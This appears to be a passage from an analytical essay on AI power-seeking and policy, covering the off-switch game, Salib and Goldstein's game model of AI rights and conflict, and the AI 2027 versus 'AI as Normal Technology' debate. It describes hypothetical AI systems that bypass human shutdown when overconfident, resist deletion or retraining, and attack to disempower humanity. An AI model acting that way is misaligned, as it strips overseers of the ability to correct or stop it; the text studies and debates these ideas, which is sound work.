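A Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. A person could ask it what to do next to achieve some goal, do it, report the result and ask again. If a short program replaced the person, the program and the AI would together form an agent, and the usual reasons to seek power could apply to it. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this requires security measures and laws as well as good design. So even if their design works perfectly, its safety depends on who has access to it.

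### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's robot, designed to satisfy human values without certainty about what they are, would still be an agent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the machine's only objective as satisfying human preferences, which it learns about from what people do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows why such a machine might leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would help or harm a particular person. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off.

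Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. She knows which, and the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot waits because the person will stop it only when the action would be bad for her, and in that case being stopped better serves the robot's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

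Survival is still useful to this robot most of the time, but not when she has good reason to stop it. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to design an agent that would accept shutdown, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. The uncertain robot prefers to leave the decision to her.

### When the machine stops deferring

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value. Suppose it is sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once and waiting are then both worth 10, provided that the human never makes a mistake. If she wrongly switches the robot off 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5, so the robot bypasses her. It does this because it believes the action benefits her, and it would do the same if that belief were wrong.

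Human error can have the same effect on an uncertain robot. Let e be the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than the 2 the robot gets from acting at once only if e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that acting at once would be a mistake. In general, when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would defer only if she were wrong less than 1% of the time.

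Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch. The danger comes from a machine that treats competent adults the same way. The more such a machine learns about people, the more confident it becomes, and the less reason it has to listen to them. This is harmful when its confidence is unjustified, which is mainly when people want an off switch.

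The paper recommends giving machines an "appropriate level of uncertainty" about their objectives. That is sensible, but the right level depends on how people make mistakes, and the machine's uncertainty has to stay appropriate as it learns. The paper's main model of human error assumes that people choose wrongly mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the machine would do for any pattern of beliefs and errors. People could easily make their worst mistakes about the most important decisions, because those are often the hardest to understand.

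A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot's goal is already to satisfy human preferences. Omohundro's chess robot could be very uncertain about those preferences and still resist being unplugged, because its only goal is to win. Training may also produce a goal that nobody intended, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. Their result gives developers something to aim for, and a warning that giving a machine a fixed objective and complete confidence in it can be dangerous even when the objective looks harmless.

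The paper proposes a way to design machines and does not address legislation. A law based on the same idea might require developers to keep a working off switch on every powerful system and to show that the system has no reason to disable it.

### Why an AI and its owner might fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the possibility that both kinds of redesign fail and people end up sharing the world with capable agents whose goals conflict with theirs. They point out that the law currently treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has the usual instrumental reasons to resist.

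They model the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AIs. "Attack" means trying to permanently disempower humanity when the AI does it, and shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it when humans do. Each cell of the table gives the AI's payoff first and then humanity's.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
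| The AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

As in the race between two AI companies, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

The game is about AI systems of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein define as strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but weak enough to risk losing a war. People can switch off a weaker system, and they might pose no threat to a much stronger one.

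Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game with this right, an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and people who exploit its labour get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it.

But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack on a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better leaving the AI alone, and the AI would then do better attacking. The AI might also doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

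Humans and the AI also could not protect themselves just by signing a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI broke it and won.

### What trade changes

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, much as the law already does for companies. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small.

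In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. An attack ends the trading, so the game becomes:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| The AI trades | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Now each side prefers to trade if the other does. The AI still has different goals and still wants resources, but it can get more of them by buying. So it no longer follows that an AI that wants power will seize it.

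Trust still matters, because each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should attack when it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people will. That threshold rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still easily dominate the systems. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, so it would show that people meant to keep their word.

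The number of trades is less reassuring than it looks because Salib and Goldstein ignore that later gains may count for less. They say that accounting for this would generally just require more trades. That is right if the two sides trade more often, but not if they only trade for longer. If each year's gains count for 5% less than the previous year's, even endless trade is worth only 20 times the first year's gains. The first year's gains would therefore have to exceed 250, which would take at least 84 trades.

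A chance that trade will end has the same effect. If the AI saw a 50% chance each year that people would run out of things to sell, it would need 834 trades a year to prefer peace.

Their model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. A real AI might keep those earnings, in which case it would compare an attack only with future trade.

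### What people could sell

Peace therefore depends on people having something to offer a system that may eventually be better than they are at everything. Salib and Goldstein use the economic concept of comparative advantage to explain how they could. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is the better accountant, but she hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

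An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might similarly pay people to look after its servers, to save its computing power for mathematics. Paying them makes sense if the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it were short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that people use.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade keeps peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less conflict between the two groups today. But neither group could have disposed of the other quickly and safely, as people fear AI could dispose of humans.

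### Whether rights would arm the wrong systems

One objection is that rights would give power to misaligned systems. An AI with a bank account could buy weapons, political influence or hardware to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to very weak systems, which people could still control, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which could win anyway. For systems in between, conflict is practically certain in the model without rights, so rights can only make it less likely or delay it.

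They admit that a delay could be disastrous. An AI that might have lost a war today could trade peacefully for ten years and then win one easily. To prevent this, they would make the rights conditional on duties. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, so that it would gain less from winning.

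The reply depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise nearly certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that granting rights leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe because some systems would grow rich and then attack. If the chance without rights is 90%, granting them is a large improvement. But if it is 5%, because most misaligned systems have only slight faults of the kind Thorstad describes, granting them makes catastrophe six times as likely. Someone who accepts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may therefore have more reason to give AI systems property than someone who doubts it.

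Bengio and colleagues accept the claim about power-seeking but think a bargain with an AI that wants to survive would probably last only until the AI could take over. They doubt that people could deter an AI much more capable than themselves, and compare such an AI to an invasive species, which competes with native species and often displaces them.

Salib and Goldstein think bargains could survive a large imbalance of power, because even a strong AI would want to avoid the damage of a war. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40% of the total on average from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that.

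If the AI in their example were stronger, with a 95% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 76% of the resources to it, and people could offer it a better deal while keeping almost 24%. But if it had a 99.9% chance and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, people could keep at most about 1%. Peace remains possible in both cases, though the terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger, as long as the AI trusts people to keep the agreement and people can hold the AI to it. The disagreement with Bengio is largely about how soon AI systems would become that strong, if they ever do.

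### The right to switch a machine off

All these researchers worry that capable AI systems will seek power, and a government could combine parts of their proposals, for instance by funding Scientist AI and requiring the disclosures that Salib and Goldstein want. Salib and Goldstein say that banning dangerous misaligned systems might be wise if it were feasible, and they propose giving such systems rights in case they appear anyway.

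But the proposals lead to incompatible laws on shutdown. In the off-switch game, a person who switches off a machine is correcting it, so the law should protect her ability to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein count the same act as an attack, and they want AI systems to be able to sue people who deliberately destroy them. That right would matter only to the kind of agent that Russell and Bengio are trying to prevent, because a machine built successfully to Russell's design would not want it and a Scientist AI would have no goals for it to protect.

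A legislature might try to keep both options open by guaranteeing the off switch now and granting rights later if misaligned agents appeared. That would lose much of what Salib and Goldstein hope to gain from granting rights early, when the promise is most convincing.

Salib and Goldstein would let people override the rights of AI systems after something like an attempted takeover, so their proposal conflicts most with a guaranteed off switch in ordinary cases. Suppose an AI has kept its contracts, earned some money and harmed nobody, and its developer wants to delete it because a newer system follows instructions better. The developer could do so under a law that guarantees the off switch, but under the law they propose, the AI could take the developer to court.

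## Agreement on policy without agreement on the thesis

People who accept the thesis can want incompatible laws, and people who doubt that AI will ever seek dangerous amounts of power support some of the same measures as people who expect it to. In Field's survey, for example, more experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks than expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

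In April 2025, two groups published very different accounts of AI's future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments should not rely on estimates of AI risk, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity, which changed the world gradually while people stayed in control of it. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

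### Whether AI could get out of control

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that ends with systems far more capable than people. It thinks ordinary computer security would fail against such a system, and compares the problem to espionage. A spam filter may work badly, but it doesn't plot against its owner, whereas an intelligence agency has to guard against staff who secretly work for the enemy. The comparison fits only if the AI has a reason to plot, and instrumental convergence is one argument that it would.

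Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They say that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people get their power from tools, including AI. They therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. For example, they predicted that AI would not forecast elections much better than trained teams with simple software. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasting accuracy may well have a limit, but that there is no reason to put that limit at the level people have reached so far.

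Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. On their account, a catastrophe happens only if a capable system first gains great power and people then lose control of it. They would prevent the first step by limiting what each system can access and monitoring what it does, whereas those who fear superintelligence concentrate on the second step and try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore grant that power would be useful to an AI and still expect people to keep it from getting much.

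"AI as Normal Technology" responds to the story of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips by describing a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For a system that only pretends to be safe, the paper relies on better ways of detecting deception, which it calls "a mere engineering problem", and on defences outside the AI, such as secure infrastructure.

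*AI as Normal Technology* does not claim to rule out catastrophe. It calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The *AI 2027* team takes this as advice to give the risk low priority, and objects that predictions of a coronavirus pandemic also depended on unproven assumptions in early March 2020.

### What they agreed on

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft of the joint essay. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where he, Larsen, Kapoor and others looked for disagreements about the near future that people felt strongly about and, to their surprise, found none.

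Much of the essay concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. All six authors thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo only just agreed, since his median date was 2030, while Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. All six also thought AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

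They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. The second point concedes little, because an economy in which machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply could hardly carry on as usual. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it because they doubt that strong AGI will arrive that soon. They think it would have to learn slowly from real-world experience, and that companies can't build it just by training bigger models.

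The policies they agreed on are more surprising. The table lists four, with reasons that the groups' separate and joint essays suggest.

| Shared measure | Why it appeals to the *AI 2027* authors | Why it appeals to Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about how companies develop AI | AI might otherwise improve itself rapidly in secret | Governments need better evidence about which harms are real |
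| Regular independent audits | A system may be misaligned in ways its developers miss | Audits catch ordinary faults and discourage companies from cutting corners |
| Keeping current AI out of control of critical systems | A misaligned system could use that control to cause a catastrophe | Software should have no more access than its task requires |
| More technical expertise in government | Officials need to notice if AI research speeds up sharply | Officials need to respond to effects that nobody can predict |

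All six agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. People can follow this rule without believing that most systems seek power, just as a bank can check every cashier's till without believing that most cashiers steal.

### Where their agreement ends

In the joint essay, the two sides disagree mainly about what happens once AI becomes much more capable than people. They agree that alignment is unsolved and shouldn't be the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls, such as monitoring and automatic cut-offs, to provide most of the protection. The *AI 2027* authors think these controls will work for weaker systems but fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider it extremely important to solve alignment before then.

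But this disagreement affects policy earlier than that, because some preparations take years. Kokotajlo and Larsen have since proposed that governments negotiate a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for AI much beyond the kind they describe. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project replies that a danger may deserve some work even if it is 50 or 100 years away. Many people now wish, for instance, that doctors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago.

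The groups also disagree about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to confine it to a few companies or countries. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that when everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw can harm them all. Their example is the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather make AI widely available, partly by letting companies release models for anyone to run and modify, though they admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control.

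The *AI 2027* team doubts that spreading a technology makes governments better able to respond to shocks. They ask whether a government that had to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But they don't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because they expect those companies to build something dangerous first. For now, the two sides are closer than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, at least on open models.

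The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". That seems fair as a count of proposals, but one of their disagreements is over whether to restrict the development of very powerful AI, and someone who expects a catastrophe would care about that more than all the rest.

### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) calls this kind of cooperation an "incompletely theorized agreement". People agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it, but not necessarily on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific.

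Suppose two judges have to decide whether a landlord must repair a tenant's boiler. One believes that everyone has a right to a warm home, and the other that the law should make people as wealthy as possible. Without settling that disagreement, they can both rule that the landlord must pay because the lease promised heating.

Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* suggests that such agreements also play a large part outside the courts, including in democratic debate. The first lecture opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. Sunstein thinks this kind of agreement saves time, but also helps keep societies stable and lets people with different beliefs show one another respect.

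In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) describes the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", without agreeing on what it requires. Such agreement helps people write a constitution together, but it leaves the hard cases for later.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which addressed the divide between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term effects. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks. They acknowledged that such an agreement is a stopgap and may break down suddenly or stay too vague to be useful.

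Disagreement about the thesis can resurface when people work out the details of a policy they agree on, such as independent audits. Narayanan and Kapoor want auditors to examine AI systems during training and again at the end, as does *AI 2027*. But Narayanan and Kapoor think most risks arise when people put AI to use, while *AI 2027* warns of a system that becomes dangerous inside the company. If an auditor has only 100 days, the first view suggests spending most of them on how customers will use the product, and the second on what the system does during training. Both sides could support a law that said only "independent audit" and then disagree over the auditor's instructions.

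### Two bills in California

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and to hire outside auditors. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the bill's opponents included companies protecting their interests, along with scholars and advocates of technological progress. Many of these scholars and advocates felt that the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons persuaded only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises. The opponents also had an incompletely theorized agreement, since they opposed the bill for different reasons.

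A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. All three kinds of measure appear in both groups' earlier essays. Supporters did not have to agree about power-seeking. Anthropic endorsed the law, although its chief executive, Amodei, doubts that power-seeking follows from first principles. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the 2024 bill, co-led the expert group whose recommendations helped shape the new law.

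SB 53 fits Sunstein's account well because it specifies what companies must disclose without requiring anyone to settle whether a superintelligence would disable its off switch. But it also shows how little such an agreement can achieve, since it doesn't require the independent audits that the six-author joint essay calls for. Agreement among researchers doesn't bind the companies that would have to let the auditors in. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even the easier measures will be a huge challenge in practice.

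### RAND's search for a shared aim

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have looked for common ground at a more abstract level. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* notes that debates about transformative AI often involve disagreement over timelines, capabilities and risks, and it proposes moving past arguments about definitions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers a diagnosis of such debates and a remedy. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese edition of that paper, describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan says this debate often obscures the more important question of how people can keep the ability to direct their own future.

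Predd and his co-authors argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it that leaves them meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. They hope to turn a polarized debate into work on concrete plans.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), explains its emphasis on agency by calling agency the capacity that lets people "set and pursue every other value". His reasoning closely resembles Bostrom's argument that survival and resources are useful to an AI, but he applies it to humans. The loss of agency he fears doesn't require an AI that seeks power. People might hand over one decision after another for convenience, until AI had shaped all the options they chose between. Someone who rejects the instrumental convergence thesis could easily share that fear.

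This aim is broad enough for rival governments to share. Yuan quotes the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. But like the agreements Sunstein finds in constitutions, this one does not settle the hard cases. An American official could argue that self-determination requires keeping advanced chips from China, while a Chinese official could argue that it requires getting them. Both could accept the principle without having to change a policy.

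### When the price goes up

People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can agree more easily on cheap measures. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both value avoiding catastrophe at 1,000 units. Audits that cost 1 unit and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth 10 units to the first person but only 0.1 to the second. If the second also expects audits to provide 2 units of benefit by catching ordinary faults, both will support them. A pause that cost 10 units and halved the risk would be worth 50 units to the first person and 0.5 to the second, so only the first would support it.

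The cases mostly fit this pattern. The two groups agree on disclosure, audits and government expertise, which governments could later change or drop, but disagree about restricting who can build powerful AI. California's narrower bill became law after its more demanding one failed. But as one sceptic in the eight-week study pointed out, people with very different forecasts can support the same expensive policy if they all find the risk intolerable.

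Low cost doesn't always lead to agreement either. Releasing a model for anyone to download costs little, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor favor such releases with some caution, while someone who expected the next model to seek power would object regardless of the cost. Making a restriction cheaper also won't persuade people who think it would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

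Agreement can also end because the systems change. Both groups want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. But the *AI 2027* group thinks it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities once developers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge even when AI is far more advanced. If developers produced convincing evidence of alignment, the *AI 2027* group might accept AI control of some of these decisions before Narayanan and Kapoor would, even though it fears AI more.

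The two groups could extend their agreement by deciding now what evidence should trigger stricter rules later. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and the two groups are working together on measurements that could show whose predictions are coming true. A rule that restricted development only after AI passed an agreed test would place little burden on developers today, but the groups would still have to choose the test. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system's abilities don't always lead to large effects in the world, so they might wait for signs of those effects. *AI 2027* expects the most dangerous progress to happen inside AI companies, so its authors would probably want the rule to take effect before such signs were visible outside them.
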